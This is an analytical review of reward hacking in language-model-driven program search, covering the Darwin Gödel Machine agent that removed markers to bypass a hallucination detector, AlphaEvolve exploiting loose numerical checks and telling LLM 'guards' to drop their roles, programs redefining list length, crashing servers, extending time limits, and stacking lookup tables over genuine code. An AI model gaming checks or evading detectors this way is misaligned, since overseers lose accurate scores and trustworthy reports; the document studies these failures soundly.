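According to Zhang and colleagues, objective hacking was more frequent when the checking functions were visible. This is plausible, since a model that can read a check can write code to satisfy it. The comparison implies that they saw hacks besides node 114, including some while the functions were visible. But they give no rates and do not say how many agents or runs they compared, so the difference could be small or large.

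It is also unclear whether the idea came from o1, which proposes each change, or Claude, which implements it. The appendix includes the edit but not o1's request. The request may have specified a structured log, or it may have been for something else, with the format left to Claude. It is also unclear whether o1 could see the checking functions, since the appendix mentions hiding them only from the coding agent.

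The missing request may be in the published logs. Zhang and colleagues' code repository links to a folder of the models' output from the paper's experiments. The repository's file list includes evaluation code for SWE-bench and Polyglot but not for the hallucination score, so anyone repeating the experiment might have to rebuild the detector from its description.

### Two events that retellings merge

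Popular accounts often treat the invented test results and the removal of the markers as one event. The language model invented the results while working on a programming task. A change to an agent's code removed the markers in a later experiment, which the researchers designed to make such inventions less common.

Only removing the markers fits the definition of objective hacking, because only that raised a score. An invented log doesn't raise the SWE-bench score, because SWE-bench tests only the finished solution. It can even make the agent fail a task if it leads the model to stop working on a faulty solution. In the hallucination experiment, the scoring was designed to penalize invented tool calls.

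Sakana AI blurs this distinction on its web page, where it gives the fake test log as its first example of how the DGM "hacked its reward function". The page and the paper also differ on other points.

| Point | Zhang and colleagues | Sakana AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invented test results | A hallucination by the model | An example of reward hacking |
| Removal of the markers | One documented agent, node 114 | Happened "in some cases" |
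| Genuine fixes | Node 96, "to some extent" | Found "in many instances" |
| Effect on the detector | "Bypassing" | "Sabotaging" |
| Purpose of the DGM's code changes | "Primarily" better coding | "Solely" better coding |

Some of these differences may come from what each text leaves out. The researchers' remark about visible checking functions implies further hacks, so "in some cases" could be accurate even though the paper documents only one. "Sabotaging" is harder to defend, because the detection function still worked as written, but the log no longer contained what it needed. The claim that all changes served only to improve coding does not fit the edit to the markers, unless that claim refers only to the main runs.

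Sakana AI credits the DGM's traceable record of changes with exposing the hack, whereas the paper doesn't say how the researchers noticed it.

A Hacker News commenter, xianshou, merged the events further, calling the fake test logs textbook reward hacking that had emerged from the self-modification process. Zhang and colleagues attribute the logs to Claude's behavior in long conversations, which can occur even in an agent that has never modified itself. The commenter also said that the system, when asked to fix the problem, tried to disable the detection instead of stopping the hallucinations, which describes node 114 but leaves out node 96.

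In an article for *IEEE Spectrum*, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick*, the journalist Matthew Hutson describes the events separately. He writes that agents falsely reported using tools, so the researchers rewarded agents for not making things up. According to Hutson, this partly solved the problem, but one agent hacked the tracking method.

A commenter on the excerpt objected that the researchers had let the tool they were studying alter the means of studying it. The criticism applies to the markers, which the agent's own code had to write, but not to the checking functions, which the researchers hid from the agent.

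### How much one run can establish

The documented evidence is one agent in one run, tested on three tasks. It shows that a search of this size can produce such a hack even when the detector's code is hidden from the agent that makes the edits, but it is too little to estimate how often this happens. If the 150 agents had been independent and only one had hacked the score, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 27.

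Even that range holds only if no other hack went unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues discuss only the two highest-scoring agents in detail, and an agent with a partial hack and a mediocre score would have attracted less attention. They also do not say how many runs came before the one they describe.

The researchers inspected the logs and code changes from the DGM's main runs and reported no case like node 114. Those runs scored agents by testing their finished work, while the hallucination score depended on a log that the agent's own code produced. This difference may explain why the hack appeared in the hallucination run. But the comparison is not controlled, because the hallucination run was also nearly twice as long and rewarded a different goal. A single run is not enough to separate these explanations from one another or from chance.

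## Where else has search gamed its evaluation?

Most of the other well-documented cases come from AlphaEvolve. Its candidates could not edit the evaluator, but they could exploit gaps in its measurements, mistakes in its code and weaknesses in other models it used. A search can also inflate scores by favouring programs that were lucky or that work only on the cases it tests, though this is usually not objective hacking.

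In *math discovery at scale*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2025) calls AlphaEvolve "extremely good" at finding exploits in the code that checked its solutions. Tao's study with Georgiev and colleagues, which covers 67 mathematical problems, reports a "cheating phenomenon" and describes several examples in detail.

### Approximate checks

Many mathematical conditions apply at infinitely many points or require two numbers to be exactly equal. An evaluator can usually check only a finite sample of points and has to allow for rounding. An ordinary solution rarely passes the check while violating the condition, but a search often finds solutions that do when they score higher.

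AlphaEvolve exploited its evaluator on the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, which concerns how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. A function's score is its smallest overlap over all shifts between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the area under it. Earlier work had proved that no function can score above 0.411. The evaluator estimated overlaps and areas by numerical integration, which measures a curve at a limited number of points and fills in the rest. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always eventually produced a highly irregular one that made the estimates inaccurate and scored above the proven limit.

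Such errors can be large. Suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by averaging its height at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A function that equals 1 within a billionth of each of those points and 0 everywhere else has an estimated area of 1, but its true area is about 0.000002.

The setup also gave the search many chances to find such a function. Calls to the language model were the bottleneck, so the researchers had the evaluator score thousands of simple transformations of each function the model wrote. The search did poorly, which they attributed to their own inexperience. They later allowed only step functions, which are made of flat pieces, on similar problems and improved on several known bounds.

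Another problem asks how few triangles a graph (a network of nodes joined by edges) can contain if it has a given share of all possible edges. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve produce 100 graphs and plotted each one's triangle density against its edge density. They joined neighbouring points with straight lines and scored the area underneath, with a smaller area counting as better. Although every point the search found was valid, the lines between them were not.

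The flaw is easiest to see with two graphs that each have the fewest possible triangles for their edge density. One has half of all possible edges and no triangles. The other has two-thirds of the edges and two-ninths of the triangles. At the midpoint, an edge density of 7/12, the straight line between them gives a triangle density of 0.111. The known formula gives a minimum of 0.119, so no graph exists at that point.

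AlphaEvolve spaced its graphs so that the straight lines cut off as much of the true curve as possible, and the total area came out below the proven minimum. Because the researchers knew that minimum, they soon realized their mistake. They replaced the straight lines with a conservative estimate that never falls below the true curve, and the search then converged on the correct answer. They had asked AlphaEvolve only for 100 lists of numbers, without saying what problem it was solving, so it had little besides the score to indicate what they wanted.

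Tao gives an example from a geometry problem by Paul Erdős, who asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. The first evaluator counted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the vertices in almost the same place.

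This works, for example, in an octagon whose vertices form two tight clusters of four, because each vertex is almost the same distance from all four vertices in the opposite cluster. The researchers then changed the score to penalize very short sides. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex is equidistant from three others, which mathematicians already knew existed, but none in which every vertex is equidistant from four.

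These exploits mainly took up the researchers' time. Tao writes that designing an evaluator without such gaps takes non-trivial human effort, for instance to replace rounded numbers with exact arithmetic. Exact arithmetic also takes longer to run, so an evaluator that uses it can score fewer candidates with the same computing power. On a problem about functions and their frequencies, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that they call leaky with a slower, more reliable one that calculates with exact fractions.

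The researchers anticipated some exploits. One problem was to find the largest sofa that can be moved around a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve described the sofa's path as a series of positions, and checking only those positions would have missed a sofa that passed through a wall while moving from one to the next. The evaluator therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. The search came within 0.02% of the largest possible area.

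A cautious score can make it safe for a candidate to choose how precisely the evaluator measures it. In some problems, AlphaEvolve set how finely to divide a curve before the evaluator estimated the area under it. Tao reports that this worked well as long as the score allowed for the largest error the division could cause, so that a coarse division brought no advantage.

### Language models as part of the test

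Two experiments at the end of the 67-problem study let AlphaEvolve write programs that call other language models. Georgiev and colleagues describe both problems as somewhat artificial, but the experiments show what can happen when a score depends on another model's answers.

The first was a guessing game. A program had to identify a hidden mathematical function and earned 1,000 units for each correct guess. It could spend 1 unit to learn the function's value at a point or 10 units to ask an oracle a simple question. The oracle was a language model that knew the function. The game ended after five wrong guesses.

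Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. But the oracle sometimes repeated the function's formula in its answer, despite instructions never to reveal the function. The best programs came to specialize in getting the oracle to repeat the formula as quickly as possible.

The evaluation budget contributed to this weakness. The researchers tested each program on about a hundred functions to keep programs from doing well by luck or by specializing in one type of function. Testing one program therefore took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so they could afford only an extremely cheap model, which made the oracle easier to exploit.

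The researchers then limited the oracle to "yes" or "no" answers. This stopped the leak, but the cheap model often got difficult questions wrong. The evolved programs still did better than programs that could not call language models, though they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

The second experiment was a logic puzzle in which three doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. Of the three guards in front of the doors, one always tells the truth, one always lies, and one is truthful only when asked about the prize behind a particular door. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Choosing at random earns $70 on average, while asking the right questions guarantees $110.

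AlphaEvolve evolved the questions, and three cheap language models played the guards. The evaluator ran each program on all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes, which took 72 model calls, and used the average winnings as the score. The search found a perfect strategy within minutes of matching random choice. The strategy was to ask guards what they would say if asked a certain question, a standard trick that makes liars and truth-tellers give the same answer.

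The strategy earned only $83 on average because the models playing the guards got confused by such questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later programs instead manipulated the guards by telling them to drop their roles and answer truthfully. One of these earned the full $110. Before this change, AlphaEvolve had proposed attacking the simulation instead of playing by the puzzle's rules.

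An honest, perfect strategy would also score $110 with reliable guards, so somebody had to read the questions to detect the manipulation. The impossible scores in the overlap and triangle problems were much easier to spot. The search abandoned the correct solution because the unreliable evaluator had given it a lower score than the manipulative one.

### Mistakes in the evaluator's code

An evaluator can also score candidates wrongly because its code makes assumptions about what they will return. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe programs that got undeserved high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. Their paper covers a three-month study in which 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments on their own problems.

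One participant reported that a program had created a new type of list and redefined its length. In Python, an object's type can define what counts as its length. If an evaluator used a list's length to award one point per sphere, a program could return five spheres in a list whose length was defined as 600 and receive 600 points. This trick works even though AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluation function.

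High scores often misled the participants at first. One said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". They checked results by looking at how the score changed over time, the mathematical objects that the programs produced and pictures of those objects. They rarely read the programs, which can be more than 1,000 lines long. A picture can quickly show that a supposed record consists of five spheres, but it is less useful when the flaw involves tiny numerical differences.

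A full run can take several days and thousands of calls to language models, so a hack that goes unnoticed can waste most of that time and computing power. Participants therefore often ran short experiments, looked for loopholes and restarted with a corrected version. An automated critic that checked for known loopholes before each run caught some, but new ones kept appearing.

Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacks a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments but do not count them. Their evidence comes mainly from interviews, messages and records of the experiments. The 2,300 experiments also cannot be treated as independent attempts, because many were modified restarts of earlier ones, some presumably prompted by hacks.

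Failed tests are another common source of mistakes, since the evaluator has to give them some score. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve a set of test attacks on a language model. Their first evaluator counted a missing response as a successful attack. Some candidates then earned high scores by making the servers that ran the model fail, whether or not the model would have given a harmful answer. The researchers reduced the problem by counting a missing response as a failed attack. They found surprises of this kind to be common.

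The best-known public case is the AI CUDA Engineer, a system Sakana AI announced in 2025 that used language models and evolutionary search to make programs for graphics processors faster. The evaluator was supposed to reject any program that gave wrong results. After outside users tested the published programs, the company acknowledged that the search had found a way to exploit memory in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the correctness check.

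The mathematicians in Bäuerle's study usually caught hacks while still refining their experiments, whereas Sakana AI had already announced its results and had to correct them in public. Speed is also harder to check than many mathematical goals. A program that skips the work will usually be fast, so any gap in the correctness check brings a large reward. A mathematician may also know a proven limit that exposes an impossible score, but the fastest possible speed of a program is rarely known.

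### Lucky scores

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Their probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started with a standard design and tested about 2,500 alternatives. It trained each one and measured its errors on a validation set, examples kept separate from the training data.

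Training begins with random numbers that can make the same design perform better or worse. The score improved sharply early in the run, but the researchers think much of this gain came from "climbing randomness", meaning that the search kept designs that had been lucky. The evolved probes improved less on a separate test set than they had on the validation set. The researchers reduced the noise by training each design several times.

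At least some of the improvement was real. The weighted error on the test set fell from 3.53% for the original probe to 2.53% for the evolved one. Each figure comes from the best of 100 training runs, chosen on validation data, so both probes had the same number of tries. When the researchers resampled these runs, the evolved probe beat the original more than 96% of the time.

Error rates differ widely between types of request, which the overall error does not show. The search's score left out jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) and false alarms on long, harmless texts. The table gives the error rates for the starting design and two designs the search found.

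| Test | Starting design | Early evolved design | Final evolved design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in long texts | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| Newly generated jailbreaks missed | 43.4% | 28.1% | 27.6% |
| False alarms on long, harmless texts | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Weighted error over all tests | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% |

The rise in false alarms is easy to explain. The starting design missed nearly all attacks in long texts, probably because it seldom raised an alarm on long texts, and a probe that catches most of these attacks will almost inevitably raise some false alarms too. The jailbreak results are harder to interpret, because the evolved designs missed many more of the known jailbreaks but fewer of the newly generated ones. These results show that performance on a test left out of the score can get much worse without affecting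 the search, but they don't suggest that the search sacrificed jailbreak detection for a higher score.

The final design's code contained odd comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues suspect that the comments came from one of their prompts, which asked the model for crazy ideas that nobody else would think of. The design still had a lower test error than the earlier one, so strange code is not in itself a sign of a hack.

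### Tests that cover too little

A search can also overfit to the test cases in its evaluator. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on private tests and found that two of the four search systems had overfit on at least 30% of their problems.

That share is based on few cases. The researchers rescored 30 combinations of run and problem across all four systems, an average of seven or eight per system. A system could therefore exceed 30% by overfitting on only a few problems, and the sample is too small to rank the systems.

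On one contest problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points and ShinkaEvolve, working separately, lost 1,610, so the problem did not cause overfitting in every system. Someone who saw only ShinkaEvolve's public score would have chosen a program that did much worse on the private tests.

The most common edits adjusted constants, and a constant that suits the public tests may not suit others. The losses could therefore have occurred without cheating, but the rescoring does not establish which edits caused them.

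Georgiev and colleagues report a milder example, based on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an n × n grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. A simple method uses 2n − 2 tiles, or 4,048 when n = 2,025, but the minimum is 2,112.

The researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a program that works for every n but tested candidates only on perfect squares, such as 36 and 2,025. It found programs that are optimal for all perfect squares. When the researchers tried one of them on other values, it was optimal for some and worse for the rest. The best arrangement for perfect squares differs slightly from the one that works in general, and the score did not favour the general one.

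This result did little harm, because the original problem concerned n = 2,025 and the researchers saw the limitation as soon as they tested other values. Whether the program succeeded depends on the purpose of the search. It worked well for finding the best arrangement on the Olympiad's grid, although AlphaEvolve could not prove that no better arrangement exists, which was the harder part of the solution. But the prompt had asked for a method that works for every n, and the program did not provide one.

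### Changed run conditions

Some programs have changed the conditions of their own runs. An early example comes from the Self-Taught Optimizer, a 2023 research project whose system differs from those in this comparison. A language model wrote programs for improving other programs, including the improvement program itself. Some of the code it wrote switched off a restriction meant to contain generated programs.

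The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024, used language models to carry out machine-learning research. When an experiment took too long, the system sometimes changed the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiment faster.

Neither change necessarily produces a false score, but most comparisons between candidates assume they all ran under the same conditions. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, for example, each program has a fixed time to look for a good mathematical object. A program that extended its own time limit tenfold might beat one with a better method, and its high score would make it more likely to become a parent.

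Unenforced limits are still a problem in newer systems, as the candidate that edited supposedly locked code in the 2026 working-memory experiment shows.

### Searches that turned up no hacks

Some researchers have looked for hacks and found none. Zhang and colleagues, for example, inspected the DGM's main runs and found no memorized solutions.

Inspecting the agents by hand was feasible because each main run produced only 80 of them. FunSearch's two million programs would be far too many. Hand inspection is also better at spotting stored answers than at spotting general-looking changes that happen to suit a few benchmark tasks, so the result is good evidence against blatant hard-coding in those runs but weaker evidence against overfitting.

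Some mathematical problems provide a different kind of negative evidence, because the researchers asked for something known to be impossible. The search may still appear to succeed if it can exploit a flaw in the evaluator.

One such problem concerns points in a plane, no three of which lie on a line. Mathematicians have proved that any 17 such points include six that form a convex hexagon. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve look for 17 points with as few convex hexagons as possible. They also gave it similar problems for other polygons. The evaluator rejected arrangements in which two points were very close together or three were nearly in line, because rounding errors could have produced a false result.

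AlphaEvolve reduced the number of hexagons to one but never to zero, and the same happened with polygons of up to eight sides. A false solution with a count of zero would have received the best possible score, so the search would have favored exploiting any flaw it could find.

A problem about cylinders gave a similar result. The goal is to arrange infinitely long cylinders of equal width so that each one touches all the others. The evaluator computes an error, which measures how far the arrangement is from perfect contact. The error fell to about 10^−23 for seven cylinders, where a solution exists, but never fell below 0.003 for eight, where a solution is unlikely to exist.

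The search could have exploited rounding errors here by using nearly parallel cylinders, which may meet only at a great distance. The researchers had ruled this out by requiring every contact to lie inside a fixed cube. In both problems, they had closed the most obvious loophole before the search began, so these results show that a carefully built evaluator can resist being gamed by a search of this size. They are less informative about evaluators that nobody has checked for such loopholes.

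## Does a larger evaluation budget bring more hacking?

All else equal, a larger evaluation budget brings more hacking, because each extra candidate is another chance to find a flaw in the evaluator. But the evaluator's quality, and how much of it the proposer can see, appear to matter more. Some searches have produced hacks within a few hundred candidates, while no comparable case has been published for FunSearch, which scored millions of programs.

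### How the chance grows

If each proposal has an independent chance h of being a hack that outscores all honest work, the probability that a run of N proposals contains at least one such hack is 1 − (1 − h)^N, as in the earlier formula. If h is 1%, a run of 80 proposals has a 55% chance of containing one. If h is 0.001%, that chance is only 0.08%, but a run of two million proposals would contain about 20 such hacks on average and almost certainly at least one.

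The chance of finding a hack reaches one half at about 0.69/h proposals, which is 69 for the higher rate and 69,000 for the lower one. Doubling the budget adds only one selection bit, but it nearly doubles the chance of finding a rare hack. Once a hack is almost certain, a larger budget barely raises the chance.

The formula also gives an estimate of h from finished runs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* describes an audit of the winning programs from runs of 200 proposals each. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions, and in 3 of 120 runs the winner failed to place them all. One of these winners placed only three transactions and scored five times as high as the baseline. If 3 in 120 is the true rate, h is about 1 in 7,900. A researcher who ran 40 such searches and kept the best program from all of them would then have a 64% chance of keeping a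 hack.

In real searches, h changes during a run. A hack has to outscore the honest programs, so h depends partly on how good those programs are. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried three search systems on Cloudcast, a task about moving data between clouds as cheaply as possible, and none beat the best human solution in runs of 100 rounds. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes separate runs on Cloudcast in which the scores of honest programs levelled off at about 0.01, while hacks typically exceeded 0.015. When honest progress stalls like this, a longer run gives the search more chances to find a hack, and an honest program is unlikely to outscore it.

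### What selection and inheritance add

Choosing the top scorer from N candidates makes a rare hack about N times as likely to become the final program. If that estimate of h applies, a user who asks a model for one transaction scheduler would get a hack about once in 7,900 requests, and a user who runs a search with 200 proposals would get one about once in 40 runs.

Inheritance then increases the number of hacks. Suppose the search picks a hacking program as the parent half the time, and 90% of its children keep the hack. About 45% of new candidates will inherit the hack, even if the proposer almost never produces one from a parent without it. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates reached its score.

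Inheritance can also help a search find a hack that takes several steps. If a hack needs two separate changes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, a single proposal has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of making both. But if the search keeps a program with the first change and concentrates on it, the search needs about 2,000 proposals on average to find the hack. This works only if the first change does not lower the score so much that the search drops the program. Long sequences of such steps were also uncommon in the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues analysed, where the winners' lineages typically had only four to six steps.

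Selection stops favouring a hack once honest programs outscore it, so further search can help when the hack's score is modest. The transaction exploit scored about 21,300, while the best honest programs reached about 4,400. The search found the exploit early in the run, and using more tokens after that could not have produced an honest program that outscored it.

### Why did a small search find a hack when a huge one did not?

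The DGM produced its documented hack within 150 iterations, but FunSearch's runs of millions of programs have no comparable published case. One hack in 150 agents is consistent with an h as low as about 1 in 6,000, and even at that rate two million programs would contain over 300 hacks. h must therefore have been much lower in FunSearch, unless many of its hacks went unnoticed.

One explanation is that FunSearch's evaluator was more exact. The token comparison is the best evidence for this, because it used the same proposer, search systems and number of proposals on five tasks. Two were geometry problems, circle packing and placing points in a triangle, and their evaluators checked every solution. None of their 240 winners was a hack. On a server scheduling task, the evaluator accepted programs that answered only 2% of requests, and 22 of 120 winners failed the researchers' check.

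Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference between 22 and zero. The transaction task's three hacks are weaker evidence, because a task with the same underlying rate would produce no hacks in 120 runs about 5% of the time.

Tests also become less reliable when they cover a smaller part of a program. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 pieces of software, from a data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but tests that combined those features were hidden. The pass rate on the visible tests exceeded the pass rate on the hidden tests by at most 21 percentage points on projects under 10,000 lines, and by up to 100 points on projects over 25,000 lines. The longer projects had about nine times as much code but roughly the same number of visible tests, so each test had to cover far more code.

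A second explanation is that FunSearch gave its proposer less access. FunSearch evolves one function of up to 10 or 20 lines, as Georgiev and colleagues note, whereas a DGM agent can rewrite its whole codebase. An experiment in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* suggests that access can matter more than the number of candidates. The experiment compared OpenEvolve with Vesper, a system whose proposers are coding agents that can read files, run programs and test their work. Vesper's starting repository includes the evaluation code.

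OpenEvolve and Vesper both used GPT-5.2-Codex to pack 26 circles into a square, with two runs per setting. OpenEvolve generated about 1,500 programs per run, and its highest score was 2.54. Vesper, with its hack detector switched off, generated between 450 and 750 programs per run and got scores above 10 billion, although the best valid packings score about 2.64. Vesper produced these obvious hacks with at most about half as many candidates. The two systems differ in several ways, so the experiment does not show whether reading the evaluator, testing against it or spending more tokens per program mattered most.

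The proposer's skill is a third possibility. Vesper's hack detector flagged 8% to 17% of GPT-5.2-Codex's candidates and none from the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. The weaker model generated fewer candidates, but at an 8% rate, its two runs without access to earlier attempts would still have contained about 16 hacks. However, the detector always used GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, so it may have missed flaws in programs that the same model wrote.

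The stronger model's rate was 17% in runs where agents could look up earlier attempts, including scores and code changes, and 8% in runs where they could not. A history of high scores might help an agent find a loophole, but two runs per setting are too few to establish that.

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, that stronger models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests. These findings are compatible because most of the gaps came from incomplete software, such as database features that worked separately but failed when combined. A stronger model is better at building the whole database and may also be better at exploiting an evaluator.

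Reporting could also explain part of the difference. The DGM researchers studied their system's safety and described a hack, while nobody has published an inspection of FunSearch's two million programs. But FunSearch's mathematical results can be checked exactly, so a winning program that produced a false cap set would have been easy to detect. Selective reporting is therefore a better explanation for the lack of reported low-scoring hacks than for the lack of reported winning ones.

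FunSearch and the DGM differ on all four points, so comparing them cannot separate the explanations. The evaluator's exactness is the best-supported explanation because the five-task comparison held the proposer and budget fixed. The table shows the counts from the two studies. The Vesper figures are averages of two runs.

| Proposer and task | What the researchers checked | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
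| GPT-5-mini, server scheduling | Winners of 120 runs | 22 |
| GPT-5-mini, Cloudcast | Winners of 113 runs | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, transaction scheduling | Winners of 120 runs | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini, circle packing | Winners of 120 runs | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini, points in a triangle | Winners of 120 runs | 0 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex in Vesper, with history | All 568 candidates in a run | 92 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex in Vesper, without history | All 338 candidates in a run | 26 |
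| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini in Vesper, with history | All 87 candidates in a run | 0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini in Vesper, without history | All 101 candidates in a run | 0 |

### Does the hack come from the proposer or from selection?

Selection can find loopholes without a language model. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects examples. One experiment rewarded simulated creatures for moving quickly, and evolution produced tall creatures that moved quickly by falling over. In another, many candidates from an automatic program-repair system suddenly got perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the test gave full marks when those files were missing.

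In a third example, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to prevent self-copying digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs, so they passed the test and then reproduced quickly in the main environment.

Random mutation produced these changes and selection kept the ones that scored well, so no part of the process needed to understand the test. The same can happen in the inner searches that AlphaEvolve's candidate programs run.

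A language model can also propose hacks that random edits would almost never produce. One Cloudcast program by Gemini 3.5 Flash searched the call stack for functions with names containing "sim", "eval" or "runner". It tried to use those functions to score several plans itself and return the best one. Writing this code requires knowledge of how programmers organize and name test software, which a model can learn from existing code.

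Reinforcement learning may make such proposals more common. Zhao and colleagues cite Thaman's finding that it raised the rate of exploits on a benchmark from 0.6% to 13.9%. If proposals in a search were hacks at those rates, the first hack would appear after about 167 proposals on average at the lower rate and about seven at the higher one. The benchmark's tasks are not evolutionary searches, so the actual rates could be quite different. Still, the finding shows that a model's training can affect h before a search begins.

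*Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked the true reward of models during reinforcement learning on a task where they could cheat. In two models, cheating began when the true reward levelled off, and in two others when it fell. Models may turn to cheating once honest improvement becomes difficult, but the cheating may instead have stopped the improvement. The trained models also cheated on two other programming benchmarks, though less often on the harder one. A search that uses such a model as its proposer could therefore encounter hacks on tasks the model wasn't trained on.

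In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the proposer and selection both contributed to the hacking. The task was to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run. An agent first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later candidate was only a lookup table of 2,900 lines, which the agent had filled by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler and storing their outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it over the genuine compiler.

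The agent came up with the table, but the search had a working alternative and rejected it because it scored lower. The agent's first attempt was an incomplete but genuine compiler.

How much each part contributes depends on h, the share of proposals that are hacks. If h is 10%, users will encounter hacks without any search. If it is only 1 in 7,900, selection is the main reason users see one. Researchers could measure the two contributions by counting hacks in a large set of independent proposals and then among the winners of evolutionary runs with the same model. The token comparison generated 8,000 independent programs for each task, but its table of exploits covers only the evolutionary winners.

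### What happens to true quality as selection grows

A hack in the archive does little harm if the search never selects it. The user cares about the true quality of the winner, which can rise with the evaluation budget at first and then fall.

A simple extension of the hit-probability model shows why. Rank all the programs that a proposer might write by their measured score, from 0 to 1. Suppose an honest program's true quality equals its rank, and the top fraction h consists of worthless hacks. The average true quality of the best of n independent candidates is then

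average quality = n/(n + 1) × (1 − h)^(n + 1)

The first factor increases as the search finds better honest programs, and the second decreases as a hack becomes more likely to win.

| Candidates | Average quality if h = 1% | Average quality if h = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 80 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| 2,000 | Almost 0 | 0.98 |
| 2,000,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The average peaks at about 1/√h candidates, or roughly 10 for the higher rate and 316 for the lower one. With 10 candidates and h = 1%, there is only a 10% chance that any of them is a hack. Further search still lowers the average, because the best honest program has little room to improve and each additional candidate adds to the risk. The example assumes that nobody notices and discards a worthless winner.

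*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports this pattern in experiments with language models, using a design that later studies adopted. One "gold" reward model stands in for true quality. The researchers train a second model, the proxy, to imitate the gold model's preferences. They then select outputs with the proxy and score them with the gold model. With enough selection, the gold score can fall while the proxy score keeps rising.

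*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that in best-of-n sampling, average true quality changes direction at most once as n increases. The proof assumes that proxy scores have no ties and are uniformly distributed after conversion to ranks. Average true quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. More selection therefore does not always end in harm, and the outcome depends on how true quality varies with the proxy score.

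Khalaf and colleagues tested the rise and fall with a deliberately flawed proxy. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy agree with true quality except among its highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant lower quality. True quality rose and then fell as n grew. When the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of responses, a less greedy selection method beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% once n reached roughly 50. With n at 50, the response with the highest proxy score comes from the faulty 5% about 92% of the time.

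They also ran a less artificial experiment with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The proxies were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Some proxies produced the same rise and fall, while others were so poor that any selection made the responses worse. These experiments used learned judges of written responses, so the turning points do not apply to programs that an exact evaluator checks.

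SpecBench (Zhao et al.) tracked the gap between visible and hidden test results after each step of a code search. The typical gap never disappeared, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as the search continued. The gap can grow even when the software improves. For example, it triples if visible results rise from 60% to 100% while hidden results rise from 50% to 70%. The widening gap shows that the visible score became a less accurate guide, but only the hidden results can show whether additional search was harmful.

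*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) measured final performance more directly. Its agents searched for machine-learning models to enter in 30 past competitions. When agents reported their own scores from tests that could change between candidates, they beat an average of 56.8% of human entrants after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. When every candidate faced the same hidden test, the average rose from 71.8% at 24 hours to 76.0% at 72.

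The two versions differed by much more than the standard errors of about four points, but the change over time within each version could be noise. A faulty test may therefore have wasted two days of computing without making the results clearly worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to inconsistent measurements, though they also saw bugs that gave perfect scores and stopped useful progress. In the improved version, choosing the final model with data from the search worked almost as well as using unseen data, so the agents had probably not memorized much of the test.

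*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) also suggests that long searches need not overfit badly. In the study, agents developed machine-learning models on eight datasets. A new agent then received the training data and a description of the winning method in 32 tokens or fewer, but had no access to the test used during the search. It largely matched the original results. If those results had depended on quirks of the test, the new agent could not have matched them, because such a short description has little room for quirks.

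The outcome changed when the researchers gave agents the test data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. The score reached a new high 102 times, and in 38 of those cases it was over 10% better than the result on separate data. The researchers changed the instruction and the data access together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

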